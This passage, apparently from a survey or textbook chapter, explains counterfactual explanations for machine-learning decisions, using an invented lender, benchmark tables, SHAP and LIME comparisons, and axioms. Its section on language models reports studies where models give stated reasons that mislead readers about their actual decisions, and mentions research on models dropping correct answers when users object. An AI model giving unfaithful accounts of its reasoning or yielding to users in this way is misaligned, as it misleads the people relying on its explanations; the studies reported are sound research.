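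Integer programming and related methods use a solver, a program that finds the best solution to a set of equations and inequalities. For the invented lender, the developer would set the solver to minimise the distance, subject to a score of at least 0, a debt of at least 0 and a whole number of years in the job. The solver can prove that no closer counterfactual exists, but it needs full access to the model's internals. The Munich slides limit integer programming to linear models. Researchers have since applied solvers to trees and neural networks too, because trees consist of threshold rules and many neural networks are linear in pieces. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, used solvers on both to find changes that guarantee a new decision over a range of inputs. In the loan example, an income of £50,000 with the debt still at £8,000 secures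 approval however long the applicant has been in her job. The researchers found such explanations practical to compute, but listing all the closest counterfactuals takes a lot of computation and is sometimes infeasible.

Another approach starts from existing data points, so it needs a set of past cases as well as the prediction function. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) describe two versions in *counterfactuals*. WhatIf returns the most similar past case that received a different decision. NICE also finds a similar case with a different decision, but copies its values into the original input, one feature at a time, until the decision changes. Suppose the nearest approved applicant has an income of £48,000, a debt of £6,000 and four years in the job. Copying the income alone gives the refused applicant a score of 0.24, so the search stops there. The result is valid, but its income is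 £3,000 higher than she needs.

The fifth approach first trains an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses an input into a few numbers and a decoder network that reconstructs the input from them. The search then varies these numbers, and the decoder turns the result back into an application. This encourages realistic combinations of features, because the decoder has learned to produce inputs like those in the data. It also requires training and checking a second model. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *Recourse Bench*, note that success depends heavily on how good the learned representation is and on whether the decoder handles categories faithfully. Some of these methods also need the classifier's gradients.

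### The cost of exact answers and of queries

Solvers that guarantee the closest counterfactual need much more computing time as models grow. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys the known results on this problem, most of which assume yes/no features. An algorithm can find the closest counterfactual efficiently for a linear classifier or a single decision tree. For tree ensembles and common neural networks, the problem is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case efficiently.

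Finding a nearly optimal answer is also hard. Artelt and colleagues proved that, for these models with yes/no inputs, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a loss within a given factor of the best possible one, even if that factor grows exponentially with the size of the model, unless P = NP.

These are worst-case results, and they leave continuous features such as income largely unexplored. Artelt and colleagues also observe that heuristics, which offer no guarantee, often produce useful explanations, and they suggest aiming for a reasonable counterfactual instead of the closest one. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) describes a heuristic for forests that finds a counterfactual for each tree and tests it on the whole forest. It may find nothing, because a change that alters one tree's output can also alter the others'.

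Methods with black-box access avoid the solver but may need a great many queries. Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, point out that a bank may rent its model from another company and pay for each query. They counted queries on random forests, averaging over 100 cases per dataset:

| Method | German credit data | Diabetes data |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 73 | 72 |
| BayCon | 1,006 | 1,239 |
| MOC (evolutionary) | 1,502 | 1,753 |
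| Growing Spheres | 3,575 | 27,463 |

Guerrero and Rojas's own method, ACE, saves queries by fitting a surrogate, an approximation of the model that takes little compute, to the answers received so far. It then queries the point where the surrogate predicts the greatest expected improvement. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) also reports that using a surrogate took fewer queries than searching repeatedly. But on the diabetes data, ACE's counterfactuals were about 20% further from the original inputs than BayCon's. Guerrero and Rojas also had to write part of the surrogate from scratch because standard libraries did not expose the quantities they needed, which is much more work than plugging a loss function into an existing optimiser.

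### Running times and success rates

Ahmed and colleagues built RecourseBench to compare 27 methods under common conditions. They used four types of model and four datasets, which covered income, reoffending, house prices and credit risk. For each combination a method supported, they took up to 50 cases with an unfavourable prediction and measured validity, the share of cases for which the method produced a valid counterfactual. They also measured running time, distance, closeness to real data and the number of changed features. They ran separate tests on sets of counterfactuals and on changed models.

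The table gives results for a linear model and a neural network with two hidden layers on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States. The times are totals over all the sampled cases, measured on a laptop.

| Method | Type of search | Linear: validity | Linear: seconds | Network: validity | Network: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | Gradient | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 40 |
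| DiCE | Gradient | 1.00 | 265 | 1.00 | 255 |
| Growing Spheres | Random | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| ProPlace | Solver | 1.00 | 3.1 | 1.00 | 38 |
| FACE | Existing data | 0.96 | 1.3 | 0.84 | 1.3 |
| C-CHVAE | Learned representation | 1.00 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.6 |

DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, is slow partly because it searches for several different counterfactuals at once. If the sample contained the full 50 cases, it took about five seconds per person, which would probably be acceptable on a lender's website. The original method took about 0.02 seconds per person on the linear model and 0.8 seconds on the network. At those rates, the million runs in Dandl and Molnar's example would take about five hours on the linear model, or more than nine days on the network, for a single applicant.

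Ahmed and colleagues write in their discussion that the method of Wachter and colleagues consistently finishes in under a second. Their tables show this for all four linear models but for only one of the four neural networks. The method's validity varied widely, and on the income data it was only 0.68 for the linear model and 0.44 for the neural network. It was 0.74 on COMPAS, which may be somewhat pessimistic, since the average over four random draws of cases was 0.875. Ahmed and colleagues had no original code for the method and wrote their own, so the figures partly reflect their implementation.

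A method can be fast and have high validity but still make large changes to the original case. On the linear COMPAS model, C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were nearly four times as far from the original cases as those from Wachter and colleagues' method. C-CHVAE's reported time also presumably excludes training its autoencoder, because Ahmed and colleagues timed only the generation of counterfactuals.

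Harder problems can take far longer. ProPlace, which also tries to make its counterfactuals robust to changes in the model, took 4.5 seconds for the linear model of house prices but 2,204 seconds for the neural network. Feature Tweak, which works through the paths in a forest's trees, found valid counterfactuals in every sampled case but took between 15 minutes and 11 hours per dataset. FACE, which looks for a path through existing data points, and C-CHVAE were quick on COMPAS but much slower on records of network traffic. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) reports that FACE took five minutes per explanation on one network traffic dataset, and that C-CHVAE returned nothing in a reasonable time on two others.

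A developer can sometimes avoid writing the search by using published software. But Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues found few implementations, and their requirements varied widely. One R package for Feature Tweak, for example, accepts only forests trained with one other package. Published code also does not always reproduce published results. Ahmed and colleagues checked whether the numbers they obtained came within 15% of the originals. All 32 did for CFVAE, another method with a learned representation, but only 57 of 132 did for DiverseDist.

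### Distances, ranges and constraints

Searching for counterfactuals is fairly easy on a small table of data. Growing Spheres found valid counterfactuals for all the sampled COMPAS cases in under 1.5 seconds, using only the prediction function. Specifying which counterfactuals are worth finding is harder, because the prediction function contains no information about that.

If the invented lender's search may change only the applicant's debt, it will return a debt of −£4,000, which is valid because it brings her score to exactly 0. Dandl and Molnar mention, as an additional detail, that features should be limited to meaningful ranges, such as positive apartment sizes. Ruling out negative debt takes only one line of code, but someone also has to decide how large a pay rise is worth suggesting, whether to suggest staying in a job for six more years, and how to weigh the two against each other.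 Artelt and colleagues note that how difficult a change is depends heavily on the application and may require expert knowledge to judge, while many software tools default to a standard distance.

Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, measured how often counterfactuals respected the rule that nobody gets younger. On a large US census dataset, a random-search version of DiCE produced valid counterfactuals 93% of the time, but only 8% of its counterfactuals obeyed the rule. For FACE, the figures were 100% and 4%. A developer can enforce this rule by fixing age at its current value, as Ahmed and colleagues did for their income data.

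Fixing age creates a new problem when a counterfactual includes another degree, since studying takes time. Markou and colleagues therefore wrote a second rule that a higher level of education requires a higher age. They also used an algorithm to infer other relationships between features from the data, and trained an autoencoder with a seven-part loss, in which the developer sets the weights of six parts. All of its counterfactuals on the census data were valid. In the version trained with the age rule, 91% of counterfactuals satisfied that rule, and in the version trained with the education and age rule, 84% satisfied that one. Violations remain possible because the loss only penalises them, so a counterfactual that breaks a rule can still have a lower total loss if it does better on the other parts.

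## How it differs from an explanation of the model's workings

Some of the search methods above use a classifier's gradients or internal structure, but the explanations they produce mention neither. Other kinds of explanation describe the model's computation, imitate the model with a simpler one, or divide its output among the features. For the invented lender's refused applicant, each kind gives a different answer:

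| Kind of explanation | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic account | How does the model compute its output? | It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, subtracts 3.2 and compares the total with 0 |
| Local surrogate, such as LIME | Which simple model behaves like this one near her application? | One that adds 0.08 per £1,000 of income, subtracts 0.10 per £1,000 of debt and adds 0.20 per year in the job |
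| Importance scores, such as SHAP | How much did each feature move her score away from the average applicant's? | Income −0.8, debt +0.2, years in job −0.8 |
| Counterfactual explanation | What change in the input would change the decision? | £15,000 more income |

The credit model is so simple that a surrogate can match it exactly, and anyone with the formula, the threshold and the average values could work out all four answers. For a large neural network, each answer takes separate work.

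A surrogate is also less reliable when the model is not a straight line. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a simple model to the results, giving closer copies more weight. The fitted model depends on how widely the copies are spread. Suppose that only income varies and that the lender reveals only its decisions. The lender refuses every copy with an income within £10,000 of the applicant's, so a straight line fitted to those decisions is flat and income appears not to matter. If the incomes range up to £30,000 either side and all count equally, the estimated chance of approval rises by about 1.9 percentage points per £1,000 and reaches 50% at about £43,300, an income at which the lender would still refuse her.

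Wachter and colleagues objected to local surrogates, which are simpler models that approximate the original model near a given input. Making a surrogate more accurate, easier to understand or valid over a wider range of inputs tends to make it worse in another of these respects. They knew of no work on conveying such limitations to laypeople. A counterfactual avoids the approximation, because the model itself produces the desired decision for the altered input, but it covers only that input.

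### Importance scores and decisions

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) starts from a baseline, such as the average applicant, and switches the features to the real applicant's values one at a time. The change in the model's output from each switch can depend on which features have already switched, so SHAP averages each feature's change over all possible orders, or over a sample of them when there are many features.

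Suppose the average applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and 6 years in the job, which gives a score of 0.2. In a linear model, with the features treated as independent, the order makes no difference. Each feature's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average:

income: 0.08 × (30 − 40) = −0.8

debt: −0.10 × (8 − 10) = +0.2

years in job: 0.20 × (2 − 6) = −0.8

These add up to −1.4, the gap between the average score of 0.2 and the applicant's −1.2. They fully explain why she scored below average, but not what would get her approved. Income and time in the job have the same SHAP score, and raising either to the average would leave her at −0.4, which is still a refusal. Raising both would take her to 0.4. Her debt appears to count in her favour because it is smaller than average, yet paying it off would cut the extra income she needs from £15,000 to £5,000.

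The SHAP scores also don't depend on the threshold. If the lender lowered it to −0.4, average income alone or average time in the job alone would be enough for approval, but her SHAP scores would stay the same.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that the most important feature for a prediction may have no effect on the decision at all. In their example, three features A₁, A₂ and A₃ each have the value 1, and removing a feature means setting it to 0. The system acts if the following score is at least 1:

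score = A₁ + A₂ + 10 × A₁ × A₃ + 10 × A₂ × A₃

The score is 22, and the SHAP scores are 6 for A₁, 6 for A₂ and 10 for A₃. But A₃ never affects the decision. If A₁ or A₂ is present, the score is at least 1 without A₃, and if both are absent, the score is 0 with or without it.

Even when SHAP is applied to the decision itself, counted as 1 or 0, systems with the same scores can need different changes to reverse their decisions. In this example, the scores become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which correctly shows that A₃ is irrelevant. A system that acts only when A₁ and A₂ are both present has the same scores. Reversing the decision requires removing both features in the first system, but removing either one is enough in the second. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a third system with these scores in which removing A₃ alone reverses the decision. A₃ can push the decision either way, depending on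 the order in which features are added, and these effects average to zero.

To test whether such cases arise in practice, they used data from a 1998 competition about a veterans' organisation that mailed requests for donations. They trained one model to predict whether a household would donate and another to predict how much. Their simulated system multiplied the two predictions and selected the 5% of households with the highest expected donations. For one selected household, they calculated SHAP scores for each prediction. They also searched for irreducible sets of features that, if changed to average values, would have kept the household from being selected.

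The search found six such sets. A feature for male veterans had one of the largest SHAP scores but was in none of them. The household's average past gift was in all six, although its SHAP score for the predicted amount was negative. This example covers only one household. The comparison is also uneven, because the SHAP scores concern the two predictions while the sets concern the decision. The search was heuristic and may have missed other sets.

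Their study of loans from Lending Club, a lending platform, avoids the uneven comparison by applying SHAP to the decision. They trained a model on past loans to estimate the risk of default, and their simulated lender refused anyone with a risk above 23%. For one refused applicant, they let only the loan amount and income vary. Each had a SHAP score of 0.5, and changing either to the average would have secured the loan. When they lowered the maximum risk by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant had to change both, but the SHAP scores were still 0.5 each.

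With many features, SHAP scores can also vary from run to run. In a third study, a model used Facebook Likes to target an advertisement at people over 50, and selected a 34-year-old who had liked 64 pages. Fernández-Loría and colleagues ran SHAP five times to find the three most important pages. Only Paul McCartney's page was in the top three every time. The list became stable with eight times as many samples, but each run then took 21 seconds instead of 3. Finding counterfactual explanations took a tenth of a second. The first was that the model would not have targeted him if he had not liked Paul McCartney's page.

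This doesn't make importance scores wrong. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that the people who designed the scores did not intend them to explain decisions. A developer who wants to know why one applicant scored 1.4 points below average will learn more from the SHAP scores than from the £15,000 counterfactual.

### What inputs and outputs leave out

Mechanistic research on neural networks often studies activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026), who applied their natural-language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into written descriptions, to a language model completing a rhyming couplet. By the end of the first line, the model's activations already represented a candidate for the last word of the second line, and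 the model then wrote towards that word.

When a model writes a rhyming couplet, a counterfactual could show that the second line would have ended differently if the first had ended with another word. This would be true whether the model selected the rhyme before starting the second line or wrote most of that line before computing anything about the rhyme. The difference may not be visible in the finished poem.

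In general, if two models give the same output for every possible input, they have the same counterfactuals, and an exact search with the same distance will return the same explanation for both. Suppose a second lender's model first estimates an applicant's age as 25 plus her years in the job. It then calculates

score = 0.08 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.20 × estimated age − 8.2

The refused applicant has an estimated age of 27 and a score of −1.2, as before. The two models agree on every application, so querying them could not reveal that one estimates people's ages. A regulator who objected to that step would have to look inside the model to find it.

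This applies only to models with identical outputs. Equally accurate models can have very different counterfactuals, so counterfactuals can reveal differences between models that accuracy doesn't measure. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) reports that replacing only a model's final classifier, which turns its internal representation into a decision, changed the counterfactuals but left predictive performance largely the same.

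A counterfactual also doesn't show why the decision boundary lies where it does. The applicant learns that she needed £45,000, but not whether that figure comes from sound repayment records, an unrepresentative sample or a mistake in the data. A description of the trained model's computation may not explain this either, because the cause can lie in the training data. In another of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples, a language model answered an English prompt in Russian. They traced this to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Editing the prompt might have shown which wording triggered the Russian response, but the developers needed to know about the faulty examples.

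Looking inside a model does not necessarily reveal how its output depends on its input. Karvonen and colleagues studied this dependence with a system that finds odd behaviour in language models and edits the prompts to see what causes it. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The edit showed that the names caused most of the errors, but not how the model processed them.

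Karvonen and colleagues then gave a second AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read the first model's activations, including the natural-language autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions for either model they studied. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly named the cause only 0.6% of the time.

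The experiment covered only tools that read a network's activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that alter activations because these come close to running the edited prompt. They suggest that tracing the network's weights or circuits might still reveal the missing connections.

A person affected by a decision may not need to know how the system works. Wachter and colleagues argued that an explanation can help people act without that knowledge. They noted that people can hold about seven items in working memory, while leading networks of the time had more than ten million parameters.

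Their argument works for a loan applicant who accepts the lender's rule and wants to meet it. It is weaker if she wants to argue that £45,000 is an unreasonable requirement, because then she needs to know how the lender arrived at it. It also doesn't cover developers and regulators, who are responsible for the rule itself. Wachter and colleagues did not dispute this. They considered research on models' inner workings important, and thought that large-scale statistical analysis would generally uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions would.

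### Counterfactuals that language models state about themselves

All the methods described so far involve running the model on altered inputs. With a language model, a user can instead ask what would have changed its answer. The reply may read like a counterfactual explanation, but it is only a prediction and may be wrong. Researchers check such replies by giving the model the altered input in a new conversation.

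In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. Each model answered a question, rewrote the question so that the model's answer would become a specified target, and then answered the rewritten version. One problem was to find the final weight of a box of sweets, which was 16 pounds. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters had to change the problem so that its answer would be 25. It raised the initial weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When given the revised problem, it answered 26.

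The table shows the percentage of cases in which the four larger models reached the target. In the film review task, the models classified a sentence as positive or negative, and in the income task they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000.

| Model | Film reviews | Income | School maths | School maths, earlier exchange visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 67 | 13 | 61 |
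| Mistral Small 24B | 98 | 53 | 0 | 86 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99 | 100 | 6 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 92 | 34 | 3 | 54 |

Maths is the hardest task partly because the new answer has to be an exact number. In the last column, the models could still see their first answer and the rewrite request, which included the target, so the figures may be higher only because the models repeated it. A user who asks for an explanation and then tests it in the same conversation could easily get a misleading result.

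Dehghanighobadi and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on six datasets. In their main results, the larger model had higher validity in 12 of the 18 comparisons, although they write that smaller models tended to do better.

Reaching the target is also not enough, since a very large change may do so trivially. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* therefore measured how close the models came to the smallest change that would have worked. The researchers built three small datasets, on income, house prices and heart disease, each containing every combination of values for two to four features. They ran each model on all 1,600 to 1,936 cases in a dataset, which gave them the model's complete decision boundary and let them compare every counterfactual it proposed with the closest valid one.

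One study tested seven language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When asked simply for a counterfactual, the models usually proposed changes that were valid but much too large. All of o3's proposals were valid, but on house prices they exceeded the smallest valid change by an average of 42% of the dataset's full span. To turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 set every feature to its maximum in 46% of cases, giving a house of 10,000 square feet with five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Across all models and datasets, only 2.9% of proposals were the smallest possible change.

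When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. The share of proposals that were exactly right rose to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset. In the loan example, the first prompt tends to produce advice like "earn £900,000", and the second advice like "earn £32,000", an income at which the lender would still refuse the applicant.

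Difficulty with measuring distance could not explain the failures of the best models, since o3 picked the closest of four options in all 1,000 trials. An unstable decision boundary could not explain them either, since 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid proposals on the income task stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the task.

A more likely cause appeared in the written reasoning of a DeepSeek model. In 30 randomly chosen examples, the model never tried to predict its own answer to the altered input, and it often referred to the classifier as if it were another system. But telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

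Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Among older models, larger ones are clearly better at reaching the target. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the film reviews, the smallest Llama model changed its own verdict with 4% of its edits and the largest with 89%. Across all the tests, this share rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

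Kalyvas and colleagues also found that an explanation can look better without being more accurate. In one condition, the models first listed the words that led to their verdict and then edited only those words. These edits usually stayed closer to the original text and more often matched the passages people had marked as relevant. But they were no more reliable at changing the verdict, and they were less reliable for the largest models.

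Tests of newer models have mostly concerned a broader question, whether a model's account of itself helps anyone predict what it will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made decisions about cases such as heart patients and explained them in ordinary prose. Five other models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

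gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The explanations achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in accuracy. A rise from 80% to 84%, for example, would count as 20%, because accuracy could have risen by 20 percentage points.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to have a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. The swap is a valid counterfactual for the first decision, but readers couldn't tell this from the stated reason.

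Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations helped the predictors more than explanations from other models that had made the same decision. They infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They asked models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, under different conditions. The models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with their measured behaviour, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when the researchers asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The most advanced models in the study, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, did no better.

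The two studies set different tasks. An explanation of a decision a model has just made may help people predict its decision on a nearly identical case, even if the model is poor at forecasting its own behaviour across many situations. Stating a counterfactual involves some of both tasks, because it concerns one decision but requires predicting the model's response to a different input.

Training can improve such predictions. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the results of their prompt edits, and both became much better at predicting whether a new edit would change their own behaviour. But in a further test with two small models, each predicted the other's behaviour just as well after training on the other's results. The models apparently learned from the data and had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour.

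Alternatively, the language model can run the test itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in a different case. It proposes giving a model access to its own API, so that the model can submit the altered case to itself and see the actual decision. A language model that assessed loans could use this access to find the £45,000 in about ten queries, as the applicant did with the invented lender.

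## Why a counterfactual explanation is called local

A local explanation concerns one decision, and a global explanation concerns a model's behaviour over all inputs. The invented lender's formula and threshold are a global explanation, because anyone who has them can work out the decision on any application. The first applicant's explanation, that an income of £45,000 would have led to approval, is local. Suppose a second applicant also earns £30,000 and has 2 years in her job, but owes £16,000 instead of £8,000. Her score is 2.4 − 1.6 + 0.4 − 3.2 = −2.0. With £15,000 more income she would reach only −0.8, and the lender would still refuse her. She needs £25,000 more, an income of £55,000. Nobody could work this out from the first applicant's explanation, because it doesn't include the effect of debt.

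### A fact about one application

The first applicant may also read too much into her own explanation. In the invented model, a higher income always raises the score, so £75,000 would secure the loan just as £45,000 would. But she can know this only if she knows the formula. Suppose another lender approves incomes from £45,000 to £69,999, and approves higher incomes only for people with at least three years in the job. This lender could truthfully give her the same explanation, but would refuse her if she had an income of £75,000 and two years in the job.

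A decision rule is monotonic in income if more income never turns an approval into a refusal. The second lender's rule is non-monotonic. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that such rules can be justified, because many real relationships are non-monotonic too. People still expect monotonicity. In an example from *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025), an applicant who needs a salary of £50,000 finds a job that pays £55,000. A nonlinear model might refuse her at the higher salary, and it would be absurd for her to have to ask for a pay cut. The paper proposes searching for counterfactuals that stay valid when people overshoot them, since forcing the model to be monotonic could make it less accurate.

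A local surrogate, by contrast, covers a range of applications, but only approximately. When Wachter and colleagues fitted straight lines to a curve around one point, some sloped up and others down, depending on the range. The line that best matched the curve at that point predicted a score of −10 for a value of −2.5, but the real score was 91.5. The counterfactual, a value of 2.15, was correct, but it gave no information about any other value.

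Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions on other inputs that the prediction alone left open. They proved that an ordinary counterfactual is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function. For any choice of other applications and any pattern of decisions on them, some such model makes those decisions while refusing the applicant and approving her counterfactual. Adding any finite number of explanations does not solve the problem.

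A counterfactual becomes informative if the applicant knows that the model is simple. Suppose she learns that an income of £50,000 would give her a score of 0.4, and that the score never changes by more than 0.1 per £1,000 of income. She then knows that she would be approved at any income between £46,000 and £54,000. A counterfactual is also informative if it is certain to be the closest one, because the lender must then refuse every application closer to hers. If £45,000 is closest by the scaled Manhattan distance used earlier, she knows that four more years in the job, a smaller change, would not have been enough. Most methods rely on heuristics, but solvers can provide this certainty for some models, so Günther and colleagues' claim that no practical method provides it is too strong.

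In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a 32-year-old who is refused a loan. She earns $50,000, has $4,000 in her account and learns from a counterfactual explanation that she needs $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that neither the higher income nor being two years older will count against her, but the counterfactual doesn't guarantee either. Lenders could tell applicants whether such changes would count against them.

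Their proposed card states the limits of the advice. The sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to raise her savings to 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that any larger amount would also work as long as she doesn't open a checking account, but that a new job or another dependant might change the decision. Similar applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and savings below 100 marks would, according to the card, get the same advice. A card from the invented lender could state that with an income of £50,000 the applicant can take on £4,000 more debt and still get the loan, but that with exactly £45,000 she can't take on any.

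### Necessary and sufficient reasons

Counterfactual explanations can also be global. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, by Leila Amgoud and Martin Cooper, distinguishes two global and three local types. Their example is a classifier that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
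| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

A necessary reason is a set of values in the present input, and replacing them with any other values changes the decision. "Hot" is a global necessary reason for the beach, because the classifier never outputs the beach in other weather. On a mild day with a climber, "mild" is a local necessary reason for the mountain, since hot weather would lead to the beach and freezing weather to the cinema. "Mild" isn't a global necessary reason, because the classifier also outputs the mountain for a skier on a freezing day.

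A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that would lead to a different decision. "Hot" is a global sufficient reason against the cinema. Local sufficient reasons contain only values that the present input lacks. Amgoud and Cooper divide them into sceptical reasons, which change the decision whatever the other features are, and credulous reasons, which need to change it only when the other features stay the same. On a freezing day with a friend who prefers reading, the classifier chooses the cinema. If the friend preferred skiing, it would choose the mountain, so "skiing" is a credulous reason. It isn't a sceptical one, because the classifier still chooses the cinema for a skier on a mild day.

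Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods produce credulous sufficient reasons. The £45,000 income is one, because it is enough with a debt of £8,000 but not with one of £16,000. If the invented lender considered only applicants with debts of up to £20,000, an income of £65,000 would be a sceptical reason, since it would secure the loan even for someone with the maximum debt and no time in the job. But that income is £20,000 more than the first applicant needs.

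She has no necessary reason. Her income of £30,000 would be one only if every other income led to approval, and £31,000 does not. Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary reasons, where they exist, seem to suit people better because they are shorter and fewer. Necessary reasons will often not exist for numerical features such as income.

The classification rests on nine conditions, or axioms, that a method might satisfy:

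- Success: every input gets at least one explanation.
- Non-Triviality: no explanation is empty.
- Equivalence: inputs with the same decision get the same explanations.
- Feasibility: explanations contain only values from the present input.
- Coreness: explanations contain only values shared by every input with that decision.
- Novelty: explanations contain only values that the present input lacks.
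- Weak Validity: putting the explanation's values into the present input changes the decision.
- Strong Validity: every input with the explanation's values gets a different decision from the present one.
- Sceptical Validity: the decision changes whatever replaces the explanation's values in the present input.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can satisfy certain combinations for all classifiers and inputs. All seven of the combinations they list include Success:

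| Impossible together with Success | Why |
|---|---|
| Non-Triviality, Coreness | Some decisions, such as the cinema, have no value that all their inputs share |
| Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | Some inputs, such as a freezing day with a reader, have no necessary reason |
| Novelty, Strong Validity | With some classifiers, no set of new values guarantees a different decision |
| Non-Triviality, Feasibility, Novelty | An explanation can't contain only the input's own values and also none of them |
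| Feasibility, Weak Validity | Replacing the input's values with the same values changes nothing |
| Non-Triviality, Equivalence, Feasibility | Inputs with the same decision may have no value in common, such as a mild day with a reader and a freezing day with a climber |
| Non-Triviality, Equivalence, Novelty | Inputs with the same decision may between them use every possible value |

The last row shows why ordinary counterfactual explanations have to be local. A method that always finds an answer and builds it from new values can't always give the same answer to everyone who received the same decision.

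Global sufficient reasons always exist, but only because a complete input with a different decision counts as one. They are also harder to check than credulous reasons, because a global reason must hold for every input that contains it, while running the model once is enough to confirm a credulous reason. For yes/no features and a classifier written as a logical formula, Amgoud and Cooper show that checking a global reason is co-NP-complete, so probably no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

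### Summaries for groups and whole models

A summary can be useful without holding for everyone. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduced AReS, a method that produces a short list of rules for subgroups. A rule for the invented lender might be "For applicants with less than three years in the job, if income is below £40,000, raise it to between £50,000 and £60,000." AReS collects combinations of values that are common in the data, then selects rules that work for many people, require little change and are easy to read. In the experiments it could use at most 20 rules.

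Rawal and Lakkaraju measured how often following the rules led to the desired decision. On German credit data, the rules worked for 99.6% of refused applicants when the model was a logistic regression, 78% when it was a neural network and 40% when it was a random forest. The rules were therefore a less accurate summary of the more complex models.

Part of the difficulty is that people need changes of different sizes. The invented lender's two applicants need £15,000 and £25,000 more income. A rule that adds £15,000 works for only one of them, while a rule that adds £25,000 works for both but adds £10,000 more than the first needs. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) keeps the direction of change the same for everyone and lets its size vary. The counterfactual for person x is x + kδ, where δ is the shared direction and k is the smallest multiple that changes that person's decision.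 If the direction is "more income", each applicant's counterfactual is the lowest income that would secure the loan.

Ley and colleagues compared the two methods on four datasets. The table shows their results for neural networks. Coverage is the share of people whose decision changed, and cost is the average change among those people. A cost of 1 means moving a numerical feature by a tenth of its range or switching to a different category.

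| Data | AReS: coverage | Cost | Seconds | GLOBE-CE: coverage | Cost | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 51% | 2.3 | 101 | 66% | 1.5 | 7 |
| German credit | 73% | 1.6 | 2,712 | 85% | 1.2 | 2 |
| Payment defaults | 7% | 1.0 | 7,984 | 98.5% | 1.3 | 4 |
| Home equity credit | 5% | 1.0 | 9,999 | 93% | 4.3 | 5 |

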